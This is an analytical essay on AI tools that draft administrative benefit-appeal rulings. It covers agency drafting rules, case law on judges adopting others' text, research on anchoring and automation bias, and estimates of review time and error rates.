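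The Social Security Administration's *Decision Writing Instructions* (2026) allow only the judge to analyze the evidence and make findings, a responsibility that "cannot be delegated" to writers. The agency revised this rule in October 2026. In the instructions to the writer, the judge must state the outcome, the step of the five-step evaluation at which the claimant wins or loses, and the finding at each step with the evidence for it. The judge must also assess each medical opinion and how consistent the claimant's account is.

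Many cases depend on the claimant's residual functional capacity, which is the most a person can still do at work despite their condition. The judge has to describe each function separately, including how long the claimant can stand and how much they can lift. The description must match the one the judge gave the vocational expert at the hearing, or the judge must explain the difference. If the expert testified that jobs exist for someone who can stand for four hours a day, but the decision finds that the claimant can stand for only two, the testimony no longer supports a denial.

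The rule also prohibits shortcuts that leave decisions to the writer. A judge may not give a finding without enough reasoning, skip a required step, or tell the writer to listen to the expert's testimony without naming the jobs it supports.

The drafter still writes to a chosen outcome, but the judge also chooses most of the reasons. Telling an AI tool only that Teresa Boyle is credible and that the determination should be reversed would fall well short of Social Security's standard. Fuller instructions would add that her log shows a six-minute call, that the supervisor conceded he could not remember it, and that she did not know about the written-approval rule. The tool would then have much less room to supply a family emergency as the ground for the ruling. Social Security's standard does not show what instructions judges actually send, but its long list of things to avoid suggests that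 some have sent rather sparse ones.

### Templates and Insight

Writers start from templates in the agency's case-processing software. The templates follow the five steps in order and prompt for each finding, and the writer adds the facts and reasons. The Social Security Administration's *Writing the Decision* (2017) requires the judge to then proofread the draft, including its dates and citations, and bans "non-prescribed standardized language" from the reasoning. Judges can use the agency's standard wording, but not their own stock paragraphs for rejecting testimony. This distinction is sensible because a stock paragraph on why a claimant is unconvincing can fit almost anybody.

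Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, describe the older process as an assembly line in which the judge gave the writer instructions, the writer returned a draft, and each worked alone. Insight, the agency's checking software, changed this by letting staff test a draft for about 30 possible quality problems while working on it. Appeals staff had it by late 2017 and hearing offices by late 2018.

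Insight extracts the findings and reasons from the draft, combines them with data from the agency's case systems, and applies fixed rules and machine learning. For example, it can check an age-related regulation cited in the decision against the claimant's date of birth. The templates make this much easier because they put each finding in a predictable place. Insight flags possible problems without proposing remedies, and its screens remind staff to investigate for themselves.

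These checks use the decision's text and structured data about the case. They could catch a skipped step or the wrong age category, but probably not a writer's misreport of what a witness said. The agency's internal studies linked Insight to better quality and faster work, although Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. Two of them, Kurt Glaze and Gerald Ray, worked on these tools at the agency, so their favorable account is not independent.

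Social Security also built a model that estimated each claimant's chance of winning. Staff used the estimates to move cases likely to win up the queue, but the agency did not show the estimates to adjudicators, to avoid prejudicing the outcome. Nevada's tool, by contrast, shows the referee its recommendation.

### Attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, a staff attorney reads the veteran's file, researches the law and writes a complete proposed decision, often before a veterans law judge has decided the case. The judge then reviews the draft, edits it or sends it back, and signs the final version. Many veterans choose an appeal without a hearing, so the attorney may be the first person at the Board to study the evidence closely.

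When an attorney drafts a ruling for a judge, the process resembles AI drafting in which the tool recommends an outcome. The judge may give the attorney directions first, especially after a hearing. Without directions, the attorney chooses which evidence to emphasize and which result to propose, and the judge has to find the weaknesses in a finished argument.

*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examines a program in which a separate team of attorneys reviewed a random 5 to 10 percent of the Board's draft decisions for nearly 15 years. When the team found a legal error, it told the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The program had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the Board. The paper attributes this to the program's design, because the Board also used the reviews to report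 its own accuracy, and correcting more errors would have lowered the accuracy rate it reported. An agency that publishes an accuracy rate for its AI drafts could create the same conflict if the people who calculate the rate are also supposed to find the mistakes.

### Signing for an absent judge

When staff draft rulings, one person decides the case and another writes the decision. At Social Security, a third person has at times signed it. If the judge who heard the case is ill or away when the draft is ready, the agency lets the chief judge of the hearing office sign so that the claimant does not have to wait.

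The Social Security Administration's *Administrative Law Judge Conducts Hearing but Is Unavailable to Issue Decision* (2019) allowed another judge to sign for an absent judge only if the absent judge had stated in writing that they had read the draft decision and agreed with it. In August 2025 the agency relaxed this requirement in a bulletin, *Administrative Law Judge Unavailable to Issue Decision*. An absent judge could then authorize the chief judge to sign any fully favorable decisions and dismissals between two dates, and did not have to confirm having read any of them.

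When another judge takes over a case that has no approved draft, however, the Social Security Administration's *Assignment of Service Area Cases to Administrative Law Judges* (2026) requires the new judge to study the case afresh.

| | 2019 signing rule | August 2025 bulletin | July 2026 rule on reassigned cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The absent judge | The absent judge | The new judge |
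| Must the absent judge have read the draft? | Yes | No | There is no approved draft |
| What the signer checks | No set review, but the signer may refuse | Whether the draft matches the absent judge's instructions | All the evidence, including the hearing recording |
| Rulings covered | Any decision | Fully favorable decisions and dismissals | Any decision |

Under the bulletin, one judge could hear the case, a writer could draft the ruling and a chief judge could sign it, even if no one who attended the hearing had read it. The bulletin's limits made this easier to defend. A claimant who wins everything has little reason to object, and the chief judge could compare the draft with the absent judge's instructions. Dismissals are harder to justify because they end a claimant's appeal without a decision on its merits.

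Comparing the draft with the instructions is also the safeguard that a tool recommending outcomes would remove. If the model had proposed the outcome and the absent judge had never written one down, the chief judge could compare the draft only with the full record.

The bulletin had a retention date of February 25, 2026, and by April it was missing from the Social Security Administration's published list, *Chief Judge Bulletins*. In September the agency still listed the 2019 rule as the latest version in its manual, so the relaxed procedure has probably lapsed.

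Mary Kepper lost her disability claim in a 2012 decision that carried the electronic signature of Osly Deramus "for" Barbara Marquardt, the judge who had held the hearing. In *Kepper v. Colvin*, an April 2015 order of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas, Magistrate Judge Andrew Austin found nothing in the record to show that Marquardt had read the decision, agreed with it or authorized the signature. At least 11 paragraphs of the decision contained obvious errors, and one ended in what looked like hearing notes, including a misspelled drug name followed by two question marks.

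Austin concluded that whoever wrote the decision had never read it through, and that Deramus probably had not either. He called it a "mystery decision" and ordered the agency to explain why he should not send it back. Neither side's lawyers had mentioned the signature or the errors. Austin could see the lack of review only because the draft was so bad. A current language model would have hidden it by turning the notes into clean paragraphs.

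### The one who decides must hear

The US Supreme Court considered how much an official may leave to subordinates in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had capped the rates that agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City Stockyards. The agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or argument and knew the case only from talking to his staff. An acting secretary had heard the oral argument but did not make the decision.

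The Court held that, if this was true, the agencies had not received the "full hearing" that the statute required. "The one who decides must hear," it wrote. The official who made the findings had to "consider and appraise" the evidence that justified them, but did not have to attend in person. An examiner could take the evidence, assistants could sift and analyze it, and the parties could argue in writing.

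The opinion leaves room for officials to use summaries, and probably drafts, whoever or whatever produces them, but less room for adopting a conclusion without weighing the evidence. Boyle's referee attended her hearing, but would still fall short of the *Morgan* standard if they signed a recommended ruling without considering whether the telephone log outweighed the supervisor's first answer. *Morgan* concerned rate-setting under a particular statute, so it does not automatically govern every benefit appeal.

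The Court also refused to treat the Secretary's claim of "careful consideration of the entire record" as proof, because an official could then satisfy the law just by making the claim. Almost the same words are standard in Social Security decisions, and a language model can add them to any draft.

The case returned to the Court in 1938 after a trial on what the Secretary had done. The Secretary had only sampled the testimony and had conferred privately with the subordinates who prepared the findings. The Court held the order void for lack of a full hearing, according to a summary on the legal information site Justia. Its main objection was that the Secretary had adopted findings written by the officials who argued the government's side, without giving the market agencies a chance to see and contest them. That objection applies with some force to AI drafts, because claimants do not normally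 see them before the adjudicator signs.

In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld a later order by the Secretary. The market agencies' lawyers had questioned him at trial about how he studied the record and consulted his subordinates. The Court said he should never have faced those questions, because examining a judge in this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and an official acting like a judge deserves the same respect.

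An official must consider the evidence, but a party generally may not ask the official whether they did. In a 1971 case the Court allowed such questions if the party first made a strong showing of bad faith, which few claimants could do. So Boyle's lawyer would have to find signs of neglect in the ruling itself, and good drafting software removes many of those signs. The software might also record when the referee opened the draft and what they changed. It is uncertain whether a court would treat those records as ordinary evidence or treat a request for them as another attempt to probe the referee's thinking.

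### Judges who copy a party's text

Courts have dealt more directly with judges who copy text written by the winning side. The leading US case is the Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). Phyllis Anderson, the only woman among eight applicants to run a city's recreation program, sued after a committee chose a younger man. In a short memorandum, the trial judge ruled for her, gave his essential findings and asked her lawyer to write a fuller set. The city objected at length to the lawyer's draft, and the judge then issued findings that differed considerably from that draft.

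The appeals court examined those findings with special suspicion because of how the judge had prepared them, and reversed. The Supreme Court disagreed, though it criticized judges who adopt a party's findings word for word and warned that lawyers may exaggerate once they know they have won. It held that even copied findings are the trial court's own, so the usual standard applies and an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous. The Court saw no reason to doubt that these findings were the judge's own considered conclusions.

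In England, a judge copied much more. In *IG Markets v Crinion* (2013), a father and son from Dublin appealed a judgment over money they owed to a trading firm. They argued that "almost all" of the judgment came from the closing submissions of the firm's lawyer, according to The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*. The Court of Appeal strongly criticized the judge but dismissed the appeal because it was satisfied that he had thought the issues through for himself.

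Under the rule summarized in the New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), a judge may use a lawyer's text extensively, with acknowledgment, but must make clear that they considered the other side's arguments and exercised independent judgment. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013) warns that such copying can make the judge appear not to have engaged with the losing side.

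Canada's Supreme Court reached a similar result the same year in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre*, a claim over a baby's brain injury at birth. The trial judge had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from the family's submissions. The Court held that copying alone does not invalidate a judgment, because the law presumes that judges act with integrity. A party challenging the judgment must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently. The defendants did not show this, but the Court set aside several negligence findings for ordinary legal and factual errors.

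These cases make it unlikely that a court would set aside a ruling solely because AI wrote most of it. Unlike a party, an AI tool has no money at stake, which removes one reason for suspicion. But software instructed to justify a chosen outcome can be as one-sided as the winning party's lawyer, and there is usually no opponent to correct it. In Anderson's case, the city saw the proposed findings and objected to them in detail before the judge issued the final ones, whereas Boyle would first see the AI's reasoning in a signed decision.

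### Two withdrawn orders in 2025

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders containing errors that they later traced to their staff's use of AI. Both explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, published in October.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Lawyers pointed out that the opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the results of earlier cases. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission or telling anyone, and that his chambers released the draft before completing its usual review. His chambers had already banned generative AI in legal research and drafting, but only verbally. He then put the ban in writing for all clerks and interns.

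Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order temporarily blocking a state law that restricted diversity programs in public education. The order named parties who were not in the case and attributed words to the law that were not in it. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a drafting assistant, and that the court had issued an early draft that had not gone through its normal checks. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and has staff attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

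Newer models make fewer errors of this kind, but both letters describe a failure to check the drafts as well as a software error. Neals's change is weaker than Wingate's because the intern had already ignored a ban. Checking Wingate's printed cases would expose an invented precedent but not a false account of the testimony, which is the more likely error in a benefit appeal. Opposing lawyers found the errors in both orders, but an unrepresented claimant with 11 days to appeal is much less likely to find them.

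### Is AI drafting more of the same?

The argument that AI drafting continues existing practice has real support. Agencies already issue rulings that the adjudicator did not write, and human drafters also misread files and reuse stock language. An adjudicator who signs a draft without reading it neglects the same duty whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Using AI to draft a decision does not determine who chooses the outcome. A Social Security judge decides the case before the writer starts drafting, and an AI tool could follow equally full instructions. An attorney at the Board of Veterans' Appeals may propose the result, as Nevada's AI tool does. Recommended outcomes therefore predate AI, contrary to what some critics say, though the older practice also carries the risk that the judge will defer to a finished draft.

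Human and AI drafters differ more in how they answer questions. If Boyle's log is missing from a draft, a referee can ask a human writer why, and the writer might admit to never having opened the attachment. A model can also produce an explanation, but that explanation may not describe what shaped the draft. However, an agency can run a tool on the same file 50 times, changing one fact each time, which wouldn't work with a human writer, who would remember the first version. Agencies should run these tests, because otherwise they lose the ability to question the drafter and gain nothing in return.

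Staff writers also have professional duties that an AI tool lacks. An attorney who knowingly invents a precedent can lose their license, and any staff writer can lose their job. A writer can also object that the judge's instructions would produce an unlawful denial. Developers can program a tool to flag such problems, but it has no career or reputation to protect. The supplier's duties come mainly from its contract with the agency, which a claimant usually cannot enforce. The adjudicator remains responsible for the decision whether a person or a tool drafts it.

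The clearest difference between staff writers and an AI tool is how many decisions one error can affect. Suppose an agency has 50 writers who each draft 200 decisions a year. If one of them wrongly believes that an employee must always have written approval for leave, the mistake can affect at most 200 decisions, and a colleague may notice it. If a single tool drafts all 10,000, every case that raises the issue is at risk. Templates can spread an error just as widely, but their wording is fixed, so staff can search for the faulty sentence and replace it. In a model's drafts, the same mistake may appear in hundreds of different wordings. Once staff find the cause, however, correcting one tool may be easier than retraining 50 people.

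Staff drafting is therefore a good precedent for a tool that writes from an adjudicator's detailed findings, but a poor one for Nevada's design, where the tool proposes the result, as a Board attorney might, and can repeat an error in as many decisions as a template can.

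## How a draft's conclusion influences the person editing it

An adjudicator who edits a draft starts with a conclusion already written, whether a staff attorney or a language model wrote it. Suppose the referee leaves Teresa Boyle's hearing inclined to believe her. Two weeks later, the tool produces a draft that affirms her disqualification because she had no written approval, and the referee signs it.

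Four effects could explain the signature. Each has its own cause and would show up in a different test, though people often call all of them automation bias.

| Effect | What happens in Boyle's case | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the outcome | The referee starts from "affirm" and does not move far enough away from it | Referees get the same file with drafts that reach opposite outcomes, and know that a coin toss chose the outcome. Their rulings still lean toward the draft they got. |
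| Automation bias | The referee sees that the draft conflicts with the telephone log but trusts the software | Two groups get the same wrong draft, one labeled as an AI's work and the other as an attorney's. More referees accept the AI version. |
| Framing by selection | The draft omits the supervisor's admission that he could not remember, and the referee reasons from what is left | Two drafts state no outcome and differ only in which true facts they include. Referees who read them rule differently. |
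| Effort of replacing the text | The referee thinks Boyle should win but does not rewrite the ruling | Referees privately record how they would decide. Those who can get a draft for the other side at once follow their own view more often. |

If an experiment only counts how often people accept a wrong draft, any of the four causes could explain the result. An agency needs to know which one is responsible, because the remedies differ. A warning that software makes mistakes might reduce automation bias, but it would not help a referee who already knows the draft is wrong and lacks the time to correct it.

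### Anchoring in judges

Most research on anchoring in judges concerns numbers. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested US federal magistrate judges for anchoring and four other errors of judgment. The sample had 167 judges, according to the legal news site Above the Law.

The judges read about a plaintiff whom the defendant's truck had badly injured, and chose an amount of damages. Half of them first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all rejected the motion, which was frivolous. They then awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from the judges who saw no motion, according to Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*

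The same researchers also tested administrative law judges, a few of whom heard employment cases that included unemployment insurance. The judges decided how much to award a woman for mental anguish after her supervisor racially abused and fired her. She mentioned a television court show about a case like hers, and about half of the judges also read that the claimant on the show had won $415,300. The median award was $6,250 without that figure and $50,000 with it. Of the 42 judges who did not see the figure, 12 awarded nothing, compared with 3 of the 40 who did. The judges' years of experience made no significant difference.

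*Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2026) found that even the number in a street address influenced the numeric judgments of 563 judges.

Boyle's appeal does not require a numerical answer, so how far these results apply to it depends on what causes anchoring. Rachlinski and colleagues describe three explanations. People may start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, the anchor may bring to mind evidence consistent with it, or it may distort the scale on which people express their answer. In an experiment that supports the last explanation, people who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but not of its height.

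If anchoring works mainly by distorting the scale, it is a greater risk for veterans' disability ratings, which are percentages, than for rulings on misconduct. The other two explanations would apply to both. For example, a draft that affirms Boyle's disqualification could lead the editor to think of the missing written approval before the telephone log. The experiment was small, but the judges who awarded nothing are some evidence that an anchor can change who wins as well as the size of the award.

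A draft also differs from a television award because it contains relevant information. A referee may reasonably give some weight to the recommendation of a tool that is usually right. But the referee may give a bad recommendation as much weight as a good one. In actual criminal cases, sentencing recommendations based on mistaken information influenced judges' sentences as much as accurate ones did.

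In the anchoring experiments, judges read a short description of an invented case and answered at once. Their task was much closer to deciding an appeal from the file than to Boyle's hearing, where the referee questions the supervisor and hears him back away from his first answer. A referee who held the hearing can check the draft against their own memory of it, at least while that memory is fresh.

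### How far people defer to software

Automation bias is harder to find than people often assume. In two experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. There was no automation bias in either experiment.

One of the two experiments also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again, whether the advice came from software or a person made no significant difference. If referees behave the same way, they will correct a mistaken denial less often when the claimant fits a stereotype. Rulings could then be unequal even if the tool made the same number of mistakes about every group.

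Officials may also be more willing to follow advice they already agree with. *‘Just like I thought’* tested a realistic mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Adding an explanation had no effect on their trust.

This result is only partly reassuring about a referee who held the hearing. A referee who believed Boyle would probably resist a draft that affirmed her disqualification. But if the referee had mistaken her nervousness for dishonesty, the same draft would confirm the mistake and give it a respectable legal explanation. The police result is much less reassuring about a claims processor who opens a file and a recommended rating together, because the processor may have no earlier view to defend.

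These were also recommendations that officials could accept or reject, not several pages of findings ready to sign. Weak automation bias toward a predicted score is therefore only modest evidence about a full draft, which can also influence its editor through the facts it includes and the work needed to replace it.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) comes closer to editing, because its participants could see a language model's guess when they answered. They moved toward the guess less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they could partly tell the difference. But participants who saw the guess without any arguments were right only 69 percent of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. When they departed from the model's guesses, they must have introduced more errors than they corrected.

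An agency therefore can't assume that human review makes a recommendation more accurate, or that frequent disagreement proves the review is working. A referee still has a legal duty to weigh the evidence, even where the software would be right slightly more often.

### What trial judges in Pakistan asked for

A trial in Pakistan offers the largest body of evidence on judges who use generative AI in their own cases. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT and randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 got the assistant and six 90-minute lectures on using it. Another 180 got both the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

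JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and used retrieval-augmented generation with 129,235 rulings and statutes. It worked as a chatbot, so judges chose what to ask. The researchers kept the conversations and classified each request by the role the judge seemed to give the software:

| Role of the software | Share of requests | Equivalent in Boyle's case |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | Nearly 60 percent | "When is an absence misconduct?" |
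| Carrying out the judge's decision | About 20 percent | "Boyle is credible. Write the reversal." |
| Taking over part of the decision | About 20 percent | "Should Boyle win? Draft the ruling." |

The last group included requests to assess what the right decision was, produce the reasoning, or write an order with little input from the judge. So some judges handed over the central part of their work, even though the Supreme Court of Pakistan had cautioned them to keep human oversight.

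The 20 percent is a share of requests, not of cases or judges, and one judge might make ten requests about a single dispute. Another might decide a case privately and then type "write the order", which would look like delegation. Conversely, a judge who seems to give the software a settled conclusion may have taken it from an earlier answer.

The lectures on JudgeGPT appear to have made judges more likely to decide first and then have the assistant carry out the decision. They also shifted use toward summarizing and improving text and away from open-ended legal questions. But the trained judges each submitted about 212 more requests than judges without access, while judges who took only the general course submitted about 25 more. Training could therefore lower the share of requests that delegate the decision while raising their number. If it cut that share from 30 percent to 15, for example,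 the trained judges would each send about 32 such requests, compared with 7 or 8 for judges who took only the general course.

Mehmood and colleagues found no sign that the rulings got worse. Courts where more judges had been trained resolved more cases, and the rate of appeals did not rise. The researchers also used a GPT model to compare rulings that each judge wrote before and after the training. The model rated the later ruling better in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with the assistant and targeted training, compared with 42 percent for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's ratings about as often as they agreed with each other.

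Neither the appeal figures nor the quality comparison would reliably detect a judge who followed the software to the wrong outcome. A losing party appeals only if they suspect a mistake and can afford to contest it. The appeal figures also stop about nine months after the first training, and the researchers could not yet observe how often higher courts reversed the rulings. The quality comparison covered clarity, facts and legal reasoning, and a ruling for the wrong side can do well on all three.

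These judges examine witnesses and find facts, so they resemble Boyle's referee more than the participants in the other experiments do. The main difference is that a Pakistani judge had to ask the software for an opinion on who should win, while Nevada's design gives the referee a recommendation in every appeal. About four-fifths of the Pakistani judges' requests were for something other than such an opinion.

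The trial randomly assigned access and training, not the conclusions of drafts. To measure how strongly a draft's conclusion influences a judge, researchers would have to give judges the same case with drafts that rule for opposite sides and compare their rulings.

### The work of replacing a finished text

Before drafting tools, writing a ruling for Boyle took a referee about as much effort as writing one for the hotel. When a tool drafts only one of them, agreeing with the draft takes much less effort, while disagreeing takes almost as much as before.

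To turn the draft against Boyle into a ruling in her favor, the referee would have to rewrite the findings, reasoning, conclusion and outcome, and change the section on appeal rights to explain how the hotel can appeal. Of the draft's six parts, only the statement of the issue could stay the same. A referee who is certain that Boyle should win will probably make these changes, but one who thinks her case is only slightly better may not, particularly in Nevada, where rewriting a draft also triggers an inquiry.

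Software can remove most of this effect by producing a new draft for the other outcome on request. The referee would then have to read the new reasons as critically as the old ones.

The form of AI help also changes how people edit. *AnchoredAI* (2025) uses "anchoring" in a different sense, to mean attaching an AI's comments to particular passages of a document. Participants who got these comments pasted fewer words and changed a smaller share of the document than those who used a chat window. They also felt more control and ownership, and their revisions were of comparable quality.

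Making small, selective edits suits a referee who writes the first draft and then asks for comments. If the software wrote the first draft, such edits leave most of its text in place, including any conclusion the referee never tested. After polishing six sentences, a referee may sincerely regard the ruling as their own even though the outcome came from the software, so a feeling of ownership is not good evidence of independence.

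### Ways to protect the referee's judgment

Telling an editor to ignore a draft's recommendation is unlikely to remove its influence. Rachlinski and colleagues describe an experiment in which some judges learned that a plaintiff would not settle for less than $10 million. These judges read a reminder that they could not use anything said in settlement talks, but they still awarded more than judges who saw no figure.

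Judges also had trouble disregarding information when the decision was yes or no. Arizona trial judges read about an alleged sexual assault, and 49 percent of those who saw no testimony about the complainant's sexual history voted to convict. Only 20 percent of those who read that testimony did so, although most of them had ruled it inadmissible. If judges have this trouble with evidence they have just excluded, referees will also struggle to set aside a recommendation, which they are supposed to consider.

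The experiment with administrative law judges gives little evidence that making the referee explain the decision reduces anchoring. The television award raised the median from $7,500 to $50,000 among judges who only had to name a figure, and from $5,000 to $37,500 among those who also had to explain it and expected a review. Each group had only about 20 judges, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and some earlier psychological research found that accountability reduces anchoring. The requirement would be even weaker with a drafting tool, because the explanation comes with the draft.

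The referee could write down a provisional decision before opening the draft. The evidence that this would help is indirect. The Dutch officers followed advice that matched a view they already held, which suggests that people who already have a view are somewhat less swayed by a contrary draft. The Pakistani trial suggests that judges can learn to decide before they ask for text, but it did not test whether this improved their decisions.

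A referee should write the note at the end of the hearing, before reading the tool's summary. If Boyle's referee reads the summary first and it omits the supervisor's concession, the note will only reflect that omission. The note should include the testimony behind the decision as well as the outcome, such as "reverse: log shows call, supervisor can't recall". An official who decides from the file would have to read the main documents before seeing any AI output, which would lose part of the promised time saving.

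The drawback of having referees note their conclusion before reading the draft is that they may become committed to it. A referee who has written "affirm" may dismiss a draft that correctly draws attention to the telephone log. The agency should therefore let referees change their minds freely and keep the notes out of performance reviews. Otherwise, referees will learn to write noncommittal notes.

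**Drafts for both outcomes.** There is better evidence for making people consider the other side. Rachlinski and colleagues cite an experiment on used-car prices in which considering the opposite counteracted the pull of a suggested price. *Confirmation bias* also found, in an exploratory analysis, that when the model guessed wrong, participants did better if they saw arguments as well as the guess.

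If the system wrote two complete drafts, one granting the appeal and one denying it, the referee would no longer have to do extra work to disagree with a draft. However, two equally fluent drafts may make an easy appeal look close, and both may omit the same exhibit. If the referee always reads the denial first, it could still anchor the decision, so the system should vary the order. A page of the best arguments for each side might give most of the benefit with much less reading.

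**Drafts without an outcome.** The tool could set out the issue, the law, the undisputed facts and the evidence on each disputed point, and leave the findings and conclusion blank. For Boyle, it would place the supervisor's denial beside his later concession, and the referee would decide whether the supervisor had approved the leave. The referee would see no recommended outcome and have no finished conclusion to replace. Social Security had a similar reason for hiding its estimates of claimants' chances from adjudicators, though that doesn't show whether hiding them worked.

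The choice of facts would still influence the referee. A draft that covers the attendance policy in three paragraphs and the telephone log in a clause effectively recommends an outcome. An official who did not hold the hearing is unlikely to notice the imbalance without first reading the underlying documents.

A draft could flag its least secure findings. For example, beside the statement that the supervisor refused the leave, it could note that "the supervisor later said he could not remember". General explanations had no effect on the Dutch officers' trust, but a specific reason to doubt a specific sentence might do more. Attaching the reason to that sentence may also encourage the selective editing found in *AnchoredAI*. Neither experiment tested such warnings.

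The main risk is in the sentences the tool leaves unmarked. If the tool never processed Boyle's log, it cannot flag the log's absence, and the referee may take a page without warnings as a sign that the draft is sound. An agency could measure this by planting errors in drafts of closed cases and marking only some of them. If referees caught more of the marked errors but fewer of the unmarked ones than they did in drafts with no marks, the warnings would be drawing their attention away from errors the tool cannot detect.

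## Whether checking a draft saves time

Nevada officials say their tool can draft a ruling in five minutes, but a referee then has to review the draft and correct any errors. This is still much quicker than writing the ruling from scratch when the appeal is long, but it can take longer when the appeal is short.

### Nevada's figures

The average time saved per appeal is:

time saved = H − G − R − (p × F)

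| Term | Meaning | Nevada's figure |
|---|---|---|
| H | Time to write the ruling unaided | 10 minutes to several hours |
| G | Time the tool takes to generate a draft | 5 minutes |
| R | Time to review the draft | 10 to 30 minutes |
| p | Chance that the draft is bad | 10 percent if the tool only just meets its contract |
| F | Time to repair a bad draft | Not published |

Department officials gave these times to The Nevada Independent in March 2026 without explaining how they had measured them. The results below assume that one draft in ten is bad and that repairing it takes as long as writing the ruling unaided. Some repairs, such as correcting a citation, would be much quicker.

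| Time to write unaided | Result with a 10-minute review | Result with a 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 minutes lost | 26 minutes lost |
| 30 minutes | 12 minutes saved | 8 minutes lost |
| 1 hour | 39 minutes saved | 19 minutes saved |
| 3 hours | 2 hours 27 minutes saved | 2 hours 7 minutes saved |

The tool breaks even on appeals that would take about 17 to 39 minutes to write unaided, depending on how long the review takes. Driscoll, the human resources consultant, argued in The Nevada Independent that the gain on simple cases "shrinks to almost nothing." By the department's own figures, the simplest cases take longer with the tool. If a referee did other work while the tool ran, G would be zero, but a 10-minute appeal would still take the referee a minute longer than writing it unaided.

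An agency's total saving depends on its mix of cases. Suppose simple rulings take 15 minutes to write and 10 to review, while long ones take three hours to write and 30 minutes to review. An agency with 80 simple appeals and 20 long ones would save about 57 of its 80 hours. With 95 simple appeals and five long ones, it would save about 20 of its 39 hours, including 12.5 from the five long ones.

The results also depend on whether reviewers reread the record, and the department has not said whether they do. At 240 words a minute, an 8,000-word transcript takes about 33 minutes to read, longer than the department's longest review. A three-hour ruling might involve 24,000 words of testimony, or 100 minutes of reading. Adding those 100 minutes to a 30-minute review would cut the saving from 127 minutes to 27.

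A referee who held the hearing may not need to reread the whole hearing record, and one who writes without an AI draft may also go back to the recording. A fair comparison would count rereading time in both H and R.

### How many wrong rulings get through

Suppose 10 percent of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches 70 percent of those. The reviewer corrects 70 drafts and signs 30 wrong rulings:

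1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.70) = 30

Reviewers can also make correct drafts wrong. If they wrongly change 2 percent of the 900 correct drafts, they add 18 wrong rulings, for a total of 48.

Referees also make mistakes without the tool. If they got 5 percent of rulings wrong on their own, the agency would issue 50 wrong rulings, about as many as with the tool. If they got 2 percent wrong, the tool would more than double the number of wrong rulings. Nevada has not published an error rate for its referees, but the rate is unlikely to be zero anywhere. Social Security judges, for example, approve similar disability claims at such different rates that they cannot all be right.

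The 70 percent catch rate is an illustration, and the real rate could be higher. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes by nearly nine-tenths, from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But it also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. A draft that leaves out Teresa Boyle's telephone log would contain this kind of error.

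A lower catch rate makes AI drafting appear to save more time, because reviewers don't repair errors they miss. If all 1,000 appeals were three-hour cases and each repair took three hours, the 30 missed errors would appear to save the agency 90 hours. Those errors would harm claimants and create work for the Board of Review when claimants appealed. An agency that measures only time will therefore rate a careless reviewer as more productive than a careful one.

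Reviewers can also save time by checking only that a cited case exists, but *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that this check will not catch a real case that fails to support the point. A draft might cite *Bundley* for the claim that any absence without written approval is misconduct. A referee could confirm in seconds that *Bundley* is a real case, but would need several minutes with the opinion to see that it does not support the claim.

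### Trials with law students

Randomized trials have found that AI makes legal work faster, though the people tested were mostly law students doing invented assignments. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 greatly increased students' speed but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues then tested two newer tools: Vincent AI, a legal product that uses retrieval-augmented generation, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. Each of the 127 students was to complete six assignments, two with each tool and two with neither. On five of the six assignments, Vincent AI cut the time by 14 to 37 percent and o1-preview by 12 to 28 percent, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some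 Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

The published version reports productivity gains of 50 to 130 percent. These gains reflect quality as well as speed, because the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), defines productivity as the quality score divided by the minutes taken. A student who finishes in 30 percent less time and scores 20 percent higher is 71 percent more productive by this measure. The time figures are the relevant ones for an agency with a backlog.

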